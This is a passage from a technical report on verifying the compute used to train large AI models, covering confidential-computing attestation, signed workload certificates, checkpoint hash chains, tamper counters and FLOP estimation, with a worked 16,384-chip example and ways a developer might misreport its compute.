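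The converse, that integrity ensures privacy, is false even on a rented machine. In Gloria Z's example, a user runs an AI assistant in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms that it is exactly the right program. Anthropic still receives the user's data, because the intact program sends the user's prompts to Claude, which is outside the TEE.

Integrity does depend on keeping a few small secrets from the party being checked. Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot needs no secret in the chip, whereas remote attestation depends on the private signing key. When the prover owns the cluster, the signing keys are inside its own chips. The spot-checking design also has to hide which steps it will check, or a dishonest GPU owner could cheat on all the others.

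Harack and colleagues use the term "verifiable confidential computing" for a system with all three properties. Nobody else could tell what the prover had computed, but the prover could prove it "exactly and completely" at a time and place of its choosing. They distinguish this from ordinary verifiable computing, which can prove that a computation happened but not that it was the only one. They know of no existing system that meets the standard, though they think current hardware could approximate it.

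### Three ownership arrangements

How much an attestation report is worth to a verifier depends on how many of the parties behind it are independent of the prover.

Suppose the developer in the example rents its 16,384 accelerators from an independent cloud company. It can send the regulator the reports it already collects for its own protection. Ruiloba Portilla lists such sharing as a benefit of attestation, because the evidence can show what code ran without exposing the data. To forge the reports by tampering with the chips, the developer would need the cloud company's help. The company also has billing records, which should show about 23.6 million chip-hours for the 60 days. The regulator can use these to set an upper limit on the work this cluster did for the developer, even though confidential mode prevents the company from seeing what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues suggest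 requiring cloud companies to report violations, so that failing to report could be a sign of complicity. This arrangement is the most favourable for a verifier, but it is weaker if the cloud company owns part of the developer or depends on it for revenue. The company's bills also leave out anything the developer rented from other providers.

If the developer owns the cluster, it is both prover and operator, and it controls the hypervisor, the logs and the building. The chip vendor is the only outside party in the chain of evidence. The developer still cannot get a sound chip to sign a measurement of software that the chip did not load, so the reports can support an "at least" claim, but an "at most" claim needs evidence from outside the developer's control, such as inspections. The developer may want accurate reports for its own reasons, particularly if it fears that staff or foreign spies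 will steal its weights. However, it can use every report for its own security and show the regulator only some of them.

A state-backed developer may use chips from a company in its own country. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced some form of confidential computing. The vendor, operator and developer might then all answer to the government whose compliance is in question, leaving a foreign verifier with no independent party to rely on. The vendor could certify a signing key that is not in any chip, and whoever held that key could produce reports of software that never ran. A Chinese verifier would have a similar objection to an American developer using NVIDIA chips, so a country can't solve this problem by insisting on its own hardware.

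The available penalties change too. A regulator can fine a company, but a treaty partner has to rely on measures such as sanctions, export controls or abandoning its own commitments. Baker and colleagues note that these measures harm both sides and would ideally deter violations without anyone having to use them.

### When encryption hides the run from the verifier

A verifier that distrusts the chips might prefer to monitor them from outside, for example with devices that copy traffic from network cables, and compare the traffic with the run that the developer declared. The encrypted links that cluster-wide attestation needs would prevent that comparison. In the example run, the verifier might see a burst of traffic about every six seconds, which would suggest training, but it could not tell which model the chips were training or on what data.

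A similar conflict arises inside the chip. The performance counters that NVIDIA turns off in confidential mode could help a verifier judge whether a chip's activity matches the declared job. But Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attacks, which used such counters to extract secrets from a TEE.

One reply is that the prover can disclose its encryption keys later, in a place where the verifier can use them but cannot take anything out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device would normally sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the outside encryption, so that it handles readable data. If the internal links are also encrypted, the procedure is as follows.

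1. The device hashes the encrypted traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover stores the data that the hashes cover, together with the session keys, which are temporary keys for individual connections.
3. After those connections have closed, the verifier chooses some of the hashes to challenge.
4. The prover supplies the matching traffic and keys to a secure verification cluster, which checks the traffic against the hashes, decrypts it and compares it with the declared work.

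The verifier can challenge a random sample of records instead of every one. If the prover has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Harack and colleagues propose running this check in a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected, and that only the results can leave. They advise using a separate key for each job, because the prover will have to reveal that key in the data centre. The prover should never reveal a chip's permanent private key, because the prover's own security depends on it.

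A prover that picks its own keys could use them to send out a hidden message, because keys are supposed to look random. Cankaya and colleagues tentatively suggest a coin-flip protocol, in which the prover and verifier generate the keys together and neither controls the result. The protocol would also have to keep the verifier from learning a key while the prover is still using it.

Training makes the storage problem much larger because most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. If each of the 128 model copies in the example sends one full set of 16-bit gradients per exchange, the run generates about 90 exabytes (90 million terabytes) of traffic. Harack and colleagues consider it impractical to record traffic between all the devices in a data centre, so they would record only what enters and leaves larger units, such as racks. Baker and colleagues would have monitoring devices keep a random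 sample. Both approaches reduce the number of keys and records that the prover has to store, but leave some traffic unexamined.

Encryption can also help a verifier that holds some of the keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which an extra processor next to the AI chip encrypts data for a chosen recipient, which could be the chip's owner or a regulator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that encrypted links could authenticate a description of the computation, which might let a verifier confirm that a regulator had approved the training data.

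Harack and colleagues go further and propose a boundary where gateways encrypt everything leaving the data centre with keys from both the prover and the verifier, so that neither can read it alone. The developer could then not use the finished weights elsewhere without the verifier's cooperation. This would give the verifier leverage like a cloud customer's, provided that nobody could get the weights out by another route. The developer would have to accept that a regulator, or a rival government, could withhold a model that had taken 16,384 chips two months to train.

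## Producing a signed record of a training run

Even if every chip in the example cluster sent a valid attestation report on day one, the reports would not show that those chips trained the model that exists on day 60. The finished weights can't show this either. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out that weights are generally not reproducible, so an auditor cannot be sure that a given set came from the inputs the developer names.

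A workload certificate would fill this gap. It is a record, signed by the chips, that ties together a job's code, inputs, outputs and compute use. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates even a certificate for a single answer from a finished model as still needing research and development, and finds no vendor that offers such certificates directly.

### Which software signs the record

The existing designs differ mainly in how much of the developer's software the verifier has to know in advance.

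AICert, a tool from the startup Mithril Security, measures the most. According to Mithril Security's instructions, it starts a virtual machine from a known operating-system image and connects to it over a channel that depends on attestation. It then sends a configuration file naming the model, the dataset and the training settings, and waits for the finished model and an attestation report. Millet, in *AICert v1.0*, describes the result as a model card that binds the output weights to hashes of the code and data and to the compute used. The card's signature comes from a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of the security chip that stores boot measurements in many computers.

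AICert is open-source software, but it is only a proof of concept for fine-tuning on one virtual machine. A fine-tuning record cannot prove that a developer did not train a model on copyrighted data, because it contains nothing about the data used to train the base model. Millet nevertheless says that AICert lets developers prove this. Mithril Security itself is more cautious and warns that users still have to judge the code and data, and that someone has to inspect AICert too.

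*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) describes a design by Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore that measures the compiled training program on Graphcore's accelerator, the IPU. A compiler turns the training script into a program that fixes every calculation and data transfer in advance, and writes a job manifest containing the program's hash. Before the job starts, a security chip on the board signs a report covering the manifest, the IPU's settings and the identities of everyone who supplies code or data. Each supplier checks the report before releasing a decryption key. If the suppliers distrust one another, each can compile the script separately and confirm that the manifests match. The manifest can describe the whole job because the IPU's program is fixed. On a GPU, software on the host computer controls what runs next, so the verifier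 also has to know what that software is.

TSMC, a contract chipmaker, manufactured the chip, and the team tested it by training small image-recognition models on a dataset of 60,000 tiny pictures. Confidential mode increased training time by 3 percent for the largest model and 58 percent for the smallest. Nearly all of the added time went to setting up the encryption hardware. The prototype used one IPU and did not yet check the loaded program against the hash in the manifest, a check that a verifier would depend on. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) date the chip and its first tests to 2020 and say that significant work remained before production.

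Baker and colleagues propose a system in which the developer could load any training program on top of approved system software. The developer would declare whether the job was training or inference, and which memory locations held the weights and the data. The system software would check these declarations against the code and the memory's contents, then sign a certificate. The software could not assume that whatever leaves the cluster is the trained model, because a developer could encode forbidden weights inside an innocent-looking output. Nobody has built this system, and Baker and colleagues list how to check the declarations when the developer may be deliberately obscuring its code as an open research problem.

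*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) relies on the chip's firmware alone to make the record. At random moments, the firmware would freeze the chip, copy its share of the model's weights to the host computer, and hash the copy. It would then store the hash in memory that only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot. The developer would also keep a training transcript, an ordered record of code, data, settings and checkpoints, and would later have to show that the training it records led to the snapshots.

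Shavit assumes an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. In the example run, that would produce about 98,000 snapshots, although about 40 of the 16,384 chips would by chance take none. The verifier would inspect a random sample of chips to read their hashes and look for tampering. Shavit estimates that an owner with 100,000 chips would need 771 inspections a year for the verifier to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run that reaches twice a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP. This scheme is also only a design. The firmware would need a way to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory, and a way to tell training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling.

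Measuring more software leaves the verifier less to check afterwards, but it restricts the developer. If the developer in the example fixes a bug in its training code on day 20, AICert and Graphcore's design would both need a new reference value. Shavit's firmware would not need to change, but the verifier would have to check later whether the transcript was true.

### From registration to the final signature

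A procedure for the example run could combine parts of all four designs. It would need hardware that supports attestation across many servers. NVIDIA has promised this support but has not yet documented it.

1. **Register the chips.** The verifier records the serial number and public identity key of every GPU and host CPU, and checks a sample in person.
2. **Agree on reference values.** Both sides settle which measurements they will accept for the firmware, drivers, virtual machine and training program.
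3. **Start and attest every server.** Each of the 2,048 confidential VMs creates a signing key and puts the public half in its attestation report, next to the verifier's nonce. With one report for each GPU, that makes 18,432 reports.
4. **Fix the membership list.** One coordinating VM lists every attested server, its chips and its public key, and signs the list.
5. **Declare the job.** The prover states what kind of job it is, how long it should take, and where the weights and data will be in memory.
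6. **Commit to code, settings and data.** The prover gives the verifier a hash of each.
7. **Chain the checkpoints.** The software hashes every checkpoint it saves and adds the result to a running log.
8. **Record interruptions.** The same log receives an entry for every restart, update and replaced server.
9. **Close the job.** The coordinating VM signs a workload certificate covering everything above.

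The membership list guards against a prover mixing approved chips with others that log nothing. Baker and colleagues warn that such chips could exchange data in secret, or that a malicious CPU could give an approved GPU unlogged instructions. They suggest that each approved chip require the chips it works with to present a certificate signed by the verifier. Alternatively, the main CPU could record the identity of every chip in the cluster and include the list in the workload certificate, so that the verifier would notice additions or omissions. Encrypted connections could then stop the prover from secretly swapping a listed machine for another one.

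Schambach and colleagues have built a small part of this for a single server. Their attestation service issues a signing key to a confidential VM that passes its checks. The service also marks that VM as attested, so that a second copy cannot use the same identity.

The commitments let the prover fix its choices without revealing them. A hash of a dataset does not disclose the data, but it prevents the prover from later substituting a different dataset. It does not establish whether the dataset is acceptable. The commitment should also cover the batch order, because training on the same 14 trillion tokens in a different order would produce different weights.

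The log works like the measured boot of a single machine:

$$h_j = H(h_{j-1} \,\|\, e_j)$$

Here $e_j$ is the log's $j$-th entry and $h_{j-1}$ is the value after the previous entry. The starting value $h_0$ is a hash of the declaration, the commitments and the membership list. If the prover changes, removes or reorders an entry, every later value changes.

Suppose the run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 weight updates, or roughly every hour and a half. Each of the 16 servers that share one copy of the model hashes the 300 gigabytes it writes, and the coordinating VM combines the 16 hashes into one entry. The whole run produces 875 checkpoints. Their hashes take up 28 kilobytes, which the verifier can easily collect as training proceeds. The prover needs 4.2 petabytes of storage to keep the checkpoints themselves.

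The chain fixes which checkpoints the prover recorded and in what order, but it does not show that training turned one checkpoint into the next. To conclude that it did, the verifier has to trust the measured software that wrote the entries or rerun parts of the job.

### The certificate and how a verifier checks it

The certificate for the example run might contain the fields below. The certificate numbers and the figures for interruptions are invented.

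| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 212 for this cluster, with the hash of certificate 211 |
| Job | Training, with start and end times 60 days apart |
| Chips | Hash of each version of the membership list, starting with 2,048 servers and 16,384 accelerators |
| Software | Measurements of the firmware, drivers, virtual machine and training program |
| Settings | Hash of the configuration, including model size, batch size and random seeds |
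| Data | Hash of the ordered batches, 14 trillion tokens in all |
| Starting weights | Hash of the random initial weights, or the number of the certificate for an earlier run |
| Log | First and last values of the chain, with 875 checkpoints leading to the final model |
| Interruptions | 100 restarts, with 50,000 weight updates discarded |
| Compute | 23.6 million chip-hours and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 3.4 × 10^25 went into the final weights |
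| Output | Hash of the 800-gigabyte file of final weights |
| Signature | Made with the coordinating VM's key, with its attestation report attached |

The prover may not want to disclose all of this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that security processors next to the AI chips combine detailed claims from many devices into a more general one. A verifier could then learn that a run used less than X FLOP without learning the exact figure.

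Some existing tools could supply parts of the certificate. Google (2025) released a stable library, developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, for signing model files. A user can check the signature to confirm that a file is exactly the one the developer created, but not how the developer created it. OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, an open format for hardware-backed records of what AI agents and other confidential workloads did. The announcement mentions software, policies, types of data and tools, but not FLOP counts or lists of chips, so a training certificate would need extra fields for these.

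For the order of the checks, there is a useful model in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), which specifies signed, chained certificates for a finished model's answers. Its verifier starts with the hardware maker's certificates, then moves on to the signature, the measurements, the model and finally the answer. Each check depends on the ones before it, and a similar order would suit training:

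1. Trace every signing key through its certificates to the chip vendor, and confirm that the vendor has not revoked any of them.
2. Check the signature and nonce on all 18,432 reports, and match the chips' identities with the register.
3. Compare the measurements with the reference values, including any approved updates.
4. Confirm that every server on the membership list has a valid report, and that the coordinating VM's key signed the certificate.
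5. Recompute the log from $h_0$ to the end, and compare it with the hashes collected during the run.
6. Match the code, settings and data with the commitments, and the model file with the output hash.
7. Compare the certificate's number with the chips' own counters, and add up the chip-hours.

A signature counts as evidence only if the signing key is genuine. If the chip-hours don't match the expected total, the certificate may still be accurate, but the prover may have withheld another certificate.

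### Noticing a deleted certificate

A prover that had trained a forbidden model could try to withhold the certificate instead of forging one. Each certificate contains a hash of the previous one, so the verifier can detect a gap in the middle of the series. If the prover withholds certificate 208, the hash in 209 matches nothing the verifier has. But if the prover withholds the latest certificate, 213, it can still present 1 to 212 as an unbroken chain.

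Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a secure counter on each chip, which software could increase but never reduce. It would record the number of certificates the chip had issued or started. The verifier would send a nonce, and the approved system software would return the signed count. If the count was 213 and the prover had handed over 212 certificates, one would be missing. The chip could record the count by burning out tiny fuses, which it cannot restore. The counter's range would have to be large enough that the prover could not make it wrap around to zero. With more storage, the chip could store the certificates themselves.

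A counter is useful only if the software that increases it was running. A prover could train a model without adding to the count if it could restart the chip with older firmware that the vendor had also signed. Shavit therefore suggests that chips may have to block a return to earlier firmware. They may also have to prove well before an inspection that they have been updated, or a prover could install the logging firmware at the last moment.

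Chips could instead keep certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The verifier would then need evidence that the power had stayed on. According to Baker and colleagues, the system software could keep a secure log of the time since it booted. Alternatively, the verifier could send an encrypted password when the chip boots and ask for it back later, since a chip that had restarted in between would no longer have it.

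Compute accounting can also reveal missing certificates. If the 16,384 accelerators were available for 90 days, they could supply 35.4 million chip-hours. The example run accounts for 23.6 million, so the prover has to explain the other 11.8 million with further certificates or evidence that the chips were idle. Baker and colleagues add that a record based on hours would have to account for overclocking, which makes a chip do more work per hour than it would at its rated speed.

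The verifier can also collect records before the prover can delete them. In one version of Shavit's design, the chip sends each snapshot's hash to the verifier's server and cannot resume until the server confirms receipt. This would make deletion pointless, but a server fault could halt training. The design also requires an outside connection, which a developer guarding against foreign spies may not want. For isolated clusters, Shavit would store the hashes on the chip.

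### Crashes, firmware updates and replaced servers

Ordinary faults leave gaps in the record that look like cheating. Suppose the example cluster saves checkpoint 400, performs another 600 weight updates and then crashes. The software reloads checkpoint 400 and repeats the lost work. A simple list of checkpoints would omit the first 600 updates, although the chips performed them.

The log can handle crashes and rollbacks if it records two kinds of link. Every entry links to the one before it, and every checkpoint entry also names the checkpoint that training continued from. After a crash, a new entry records the time, the number of updates lost and the hash of the restored checkpoint. If the developer later abandons a week of unstable training and returns to older weights, the abandoned branch stays in the log, and the verifier can still trace the final model back to its starting weights.

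Work repeated after crashes can add up to a lot of compute. If the run crashes 100 times and loses 500 updates each time, the chips repeat 50,000 updates, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is twice the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. A prover could try to pass off a separate training job as lost work, so the certificate has to count every update, not only those that led to the final weights. Short progress entries every few minutes would leave little unrecorded time before each crash.

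Graphcore's design deals with restarts in more detail than the others. One counter goes up at every restart and another at every checkpoint. Each block of an encrypted checkpoint carries both numbers and the identity of the chip that wrote it, so a chip can reject a block that belongs somewhere else. The key that decrypts the checkpoint depends on secret numbers from all the participants, and the job cannot resume unless they all agree. If the verifier were a participant, it would learn of every restart. In the example, it would also have to respond 100 times in 60 days, at any hour, while 16,384 accelerators sat idle. The prototype did not implement secure restarts.

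The design also does not guarantee that a job resumes from its latest checkpoint. Vaswani and colleagues say this guarantee would need some form of trusted permanent storage. A prover could reach checkpoint 430, then claim that the last one was 400 and train a second version from there. A verifier that had collected the hash of each checkpoint would know that 430 existed and could refuse the restart or require the log to show a new branch.

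A firmware update causes a different problem, because the updated server's measurements no longer match the reference values. On Graphcore's boards, the signing keys change too, since the security chip derives them partly from the hash of its own software, and the factory certificates for the old keys no longer apply. Graphcore solves this with an identity key that survives updates and signs the new keys. The company also issues a certificate listing the new software's measurement, and the verifier checks both. During a long training run, each server would leave the membership list, update, attest again and rejoin, with log entries when it leaves and when it rejoins. The developer and verifier should agree in advance whether the vendor's approval of an update is enough. Otherwise, an urgent security fix during the run could force the developer to choose between running vulnerable firmware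 and pausing the cluster while the verifier examines the new version.

Crashes also make deleted certificates harder to detect. A chip that loses power loses any certificate in its ordinary memory, and the verifier cannot tell this from deliberate deletion. If a counter includes unfinished certificates, it will also count any that the crash kept the chip from completing. To reduce the uncertainty, each server could regularly send its latest log hash to several others on the membership list. If a server failed, the surviving servers could sign an entry with its last hash and when they lost contact.

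The developer also needs to replace failed servers quickly, so it could register and attest 52 spares before training starts. When a server fails, the coordinating VM would replace it with a spare and sign an updated list. The other servers would then accept connections from the spare and refuse those from the failed server. A repaired server would have to attest again before returning, because the repair may have changed its chips or software. The verifier would also need a record of the spares' idle time, because their 416 accelerators could perform 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days at full speed.

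## Measuring how much compute the run used

The workload certificate for the example run gives its compute as both 23.6 million chip-hours and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Working out the chip-hours takes only a list of chips and a clock. The FLOP figure is harder to determine. An attestation report identifies software but doesn't count arithmetic operations, so the FLOP has to be estimated from other parts of the record.

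### Three estimates of the same run

The European Commission (2025) offers developers two formulas in its guidelines. The hardware-based formula is

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ is the time in seconds, and $H$ is each chip's peak rate in FLOP/s. $U$ is the utilization, the average share of the peak rate that the chips achieved. Setting $U$ to 1 gives the cluster's capacity, the most computation it could have done in that time. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

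The architecture-based formula ignores the chips and starts from the model:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Training a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, takes about $6PD$ operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more.

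| Estimate | Calculation for the example | FLOP | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 16,384 × 10^15 × 5,184,000 | 8.5 × 10^25 | Too high, provided the peak rate is right |
| Utilization | Capacity × 40 percent | 3.4 × 10^25 | Either way, depending on the utilization figure |
| Model-based | 6 × 400 billion × 14 trillion | 3.4 × 10^25 | Usually too low as a count of what the chips did |

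These numbers are realistic for a large dense model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has nearly the same number of parameters.

Capacity alone is enough to prove a claim of "under 10^26", but a claim of "under 5 × 10^25" holds only if utilization stayed below 59 percent. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and that about 50 percent is common in training. The second claim is therefore plausible for an ordinary run, but chip time alone can't prove it.

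The match between the last two rows of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers often calculate utilization by dividing the model-based figure by the capacity. If the 40 percent came from that division, the two rows had to agree. The utilization estimate is a separate check only if someone measured utilization in another way. Even then, the verifier has to know how utilization was defined, because many monitoring tools use the term for the share of time in which a GPU was running any program at all. By that definition, a GPU that spends most of its time waiting for memory can show close to 100 percent utilization.

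Compute estimates depend heavily on the utilization figure used. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in both of its hardware-based examples. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a family of language models, estimates the larger model's training compute at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using utilization figures measured while training the smaller one. Assuming 30 percent throughout would have given less than half as much. The developer's figures imply an average of about 65 percent, well above what Baker and colleagues call common, so a verifier would want to know how the developer measured utilization.

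Utilization also changes between phases of a project. *EngGPT2* (2026), another developer's report, calculates compute phase by phase and explains that utilization is low after pretraining because the model generates text one token at a time, the batches are small, and the chips often stop to synchronize. A certificate should therefore give a separate figure for each phase.

### Numerical precision and clock speed

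The example cluster's capacity is about 15 percent below 10^26 FLOP. A peak rate 18 percent higher than the verifier assumed would use up that margin. This could happen in two main ways.

The first is lower precision, because 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed would double the capacity. The prover does not have to rule this out for the whole run. If the chips spent a fraction $f$ of their time on 8-bit arithmetic, the capacity is

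$$8.5 \times 10^{25} \times (1 + f)$$

This reaches 10^26 when $f$ is about 0.18, or a little under 11 days out of 60. The prover can still support the claim by showing that the chips used 16-bit arithmetic for the rest of the time.

An ordinary attestation report does not show which number format a training run used. It identifies the GPU's firmware and driver, but the training program sets the format and can use a different one for each operation. A measurement of the training program would help if someone had read the code and confirmed when it uses 8-bit arithmetic. Without such evidence, the verifier has to assume the run used the fastest format the chip supports.

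The second way is to overclock the chips. Baker and colleagues note that operations per second rise in proportion to clock speed, so running the chips 18 percent faster would also break the limit. Heat and power supply make this difficult to sustain, and in practice they often slow the chips down. Meta noticed its throughput vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day while training Llama 3. One remedy for overclocking would be for the chips to log clock cycles as well as seconds, because a chip's design fixes how many operations it can perform per cycle.

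The verifier must also pick the right peak rate from the data sheet. When multiplying matrices, NVIDIA's GPUs can skip half of the multiplications if enough of a matrix's entries are zero in a regular pattern, and the company advertises a doubled rate that counts the skipped multiplications. For the H100, the European Commission uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, the rate without this feature. A developer that used the doubled rate and left its utilization figure unchanged would report twice the true compute. If the vendor might be colluding with the prover, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the rate against known reference chips, or dismantling a sample layer by layer to examine the circuits.

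### Work that the model-based formula misses

When a model makes predictions, it produces intermediate results called activations, which are used again to calculate the gradient. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later. Recomputing all of them means running the prediction step twice, which raises the six in the formula to eight and the example's total from 3.4 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model FLOP utilization, which counts each operation once, from hardware FLOP utilization, which includes the repeats. In this case, model FLOP utilization would be 40 percent and hardware FLOP utilization would be 53 percent.

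The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation done to save memory out of the EU total. The certificate's figure of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP also excludes it, but includes the 50,000 weight updates that the cluster lost to crashes and had to repeat. Including the recomputation as well gives 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. These figures can all be correct for the same run, so a certificate has to state which operations it counts.

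The formula also ignores attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention costs more per token as passages get longer. In a footnote, the European Commission treats this cost as negligible if the model has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. This looks like a slip. For passages of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has vastly more parameters than that. The standard derivation compares the passage length with the model's *width*, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token:

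$$\frac{\text{attention cost}}{6PD} \approx \frac{\text{passage length}}{12 \times \text{width}}$$

Suppose the example model has a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 4 percent to the compute if the training passages are 8,192 tokens long, but two thirds if they are 131,072 tokens long. Using the longer passages throughout training would bring the total to 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP and make the "under 5 × 10^25" claim false. Developers usually train on very long passages only for a short phase. In *EngGPT2*, long-context training accounts for about 2,000 of roughly 250,000 GPU-hours. The verifier can check whether a run followed this pattern if the certificate includes passage lengths.

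The formula can greatly overestimate the compute for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, $P$ should be the number of *active* parameters per token, as in *Thomson*. If the example model had 400 billion parameters but used only 40 billion for each token, its training would take 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the dense figure. DeepSeek-V3, a real mixture-of-experts model, has a reported total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier that knows only the size of the weights file cannot tell which figure applies, so it needs evidence about the architecture from the measured code.

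### Counting operations on the chip

Hardware performance counters could replace some of these estimates with measurements. They are circuits that count events inside a chip, such as the number of cycles in which its matrix-multiplication units were busy. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who trusted on-chip counters would not need outside sensors to infer how much compute the chips used.

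The counter readings must be signed. If the GPU's firmware signs them, the verifier relies on the chip vendor, as it already does for attestation. If software in the confidential VM reads the counters and signs the result, the verifier also has to know that this software reports them accurately, which depends on its measurement and on someone having examined the code. NVIDIA's current attestation procedures include neither kind of signature, and its confidential mode turns the counters off. NVIDIA would have to let approved software read the counters while blocking all other access.

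The risk of leaks depends on how often the readings leave the chip. Frequent readings could expose the timing of individual steps, and attackers have already used such counters to extract secrets from a TEE. A single total for 60 days reveals much less, but dividing it by the cluster's capacity still shows how efficiently the developer trains. A verifier that also knows the number of tokens can estimate the model's size. A developer that wants to keep these facts private could have the signing software release only a statement that the total was below an agreed limit.

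A counter also does not show which model the operations were for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a way to link operations to a model. A security processor next to each AI chip would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. The verifier could then trace the receipts from the finished weights back to the random starting weights and add up the recorded amounts.

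The software must avoid counting the same work twice when it adds receipts. Suppose each of the example's 128 model copies performs $w$ operations per weight update. After the first exchange of gradients, all the copies hold weights that took $128w$ operations to produce. Each copy then performs another $w$, so its receipt records $129w$. If the software simply adds the 128 receipts at the second exchange, it gets $16{,}512w$, although the cluster has performed only $256w$. The receipts therefore need to record where the work came from as well as its amount.

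### Detecting a figure that is too low

A prover that wants to stay below a limit can understate any of the inputs, but utilization is the easiest to understate because doing so requires no false records of chips or time. If the example cluster had run at 50 percent utilization, it would have performed 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By assuming 30 percent, the prover could report 2.5 × 10^25. The true figure would then be two thirds higher than the reported one, well outside the European Commission's 30 percent margin. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, which at least makes a low assumption visible.

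A prover might also mislabel some of its training as testing, or as recomputation of activations. The guidelines exclude diagnostic processes such as evaluation and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The chips would have done the same arithmetic either way, so counters alone would not reveal the false label.

The safest rule for a verifier checking an upper limit is to use the highest figure consistent with the evidence. If the chips support fast 8-bit arithmetic and the prover supplies only chip time, that figure is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Evidence of 16-bit arithmetic lowers it to 8.5 × 10^25. Signed counter readings might lower it to 4.7 × 10^25, and a code review that identifies the recomputed operations would lower it to 3.6 × 10^25. An honest prover can then decide how much to disclose based on how far below the limit the figure needs to be.

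### Detecting a figure that is too high

A prover may have a reason to exaggerate a run's compute even when laws set upper limits. It could inflate the figure for a permitted job to explain chip time that it spent on a forbidden one.

If the example run's utilization were 50 percent, higher than the prover admits, the declared training would take only 48 days, leaving 12 days for something else. The prover could spread this spare time across the run to avoid a suspicious gap at the end. Each update would take 4.7 seconds, but the prover could log one every 5.9 seconds and use the remaining time to train a second model. Over 60 days, the second model would receive 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than eight times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

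To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume that declared work ran efficiently, and credit the prover only with the chip-hours it should have needed:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared model FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per chip-hour} \times U}$$

Here the verifier chooses a *high* value for $U$. At 50 percent, the declared training in the example accounts for about 19 million chip-hours. When the verifier adds up the cluster's jobs, the prover has to explain nearly five million more.

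An honest developer whose code really ran at 40 percent would face the same demand. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilization that developers achieve in practice instead of a theoretical maximum. The verifier could also help the prover make its code more efficient, perhaps with compensation. They also suggest that the prover may have to submit two versions of its code, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the original speed. The verifier could confirm that both produce similar results and use the fast one to see how long the work should take.

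Attestation could reduce the number of false alarms. If the record shows that the chips ran a known program for all 60 days, and that program contains no second job, then the run was merely inefficient. This is one reason to measure the training program as well as the firmware beneath it.

A dishonest prover can also use recomputation as an excuse for a discrepancy in FLOP. If counters show 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the model-based formula gives 3.4 × 10^25, the prover can attribute the difference of 1.1 × 10^25 to recomputed activations. That difference alone exceeds the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues propose capping the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP that a prover may claim. A cap of one would remove the excuse, but it would force developers to store every activation, which would make training substantially less efficient.

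There can also be a simpler motive to exaggerate, because a higher figure for the original model raises the EU's one-third limit on how much compute companies can use to modify it before they take on a provider's duties. If the original developer claimed 6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.4 × 10^25, the limit would rise from 1.1 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25.

### How a cloud bill compares

A verifier could also estimate compute from a cloud company's records. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose "compute provisioning audits" for use if the US decides to limit how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. The cloud company would do the following:

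1. Collect its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer.
2. Multiply the number of accelerators by their peak rate, the active time and the utilization.
3. Add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the accelerator-hours on its bills.
4. Report the FLOP for each customer twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor.

This is the same hardware-based formula that the European Commission uses, and its weakness is that it needs a utilization figure, which the cloud company may be unable to measure. In that case, Avellar and Grunewald would let the company use a default value or infer the compute from power consumption. For the example run's 23.6 million chip-hours, a default of 30 percent gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a default of 50 percent gives 4.2 × 10^25. A default is more likely to be needed in confidential mode, which hides the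 GPU's performance counters from the cloud company.

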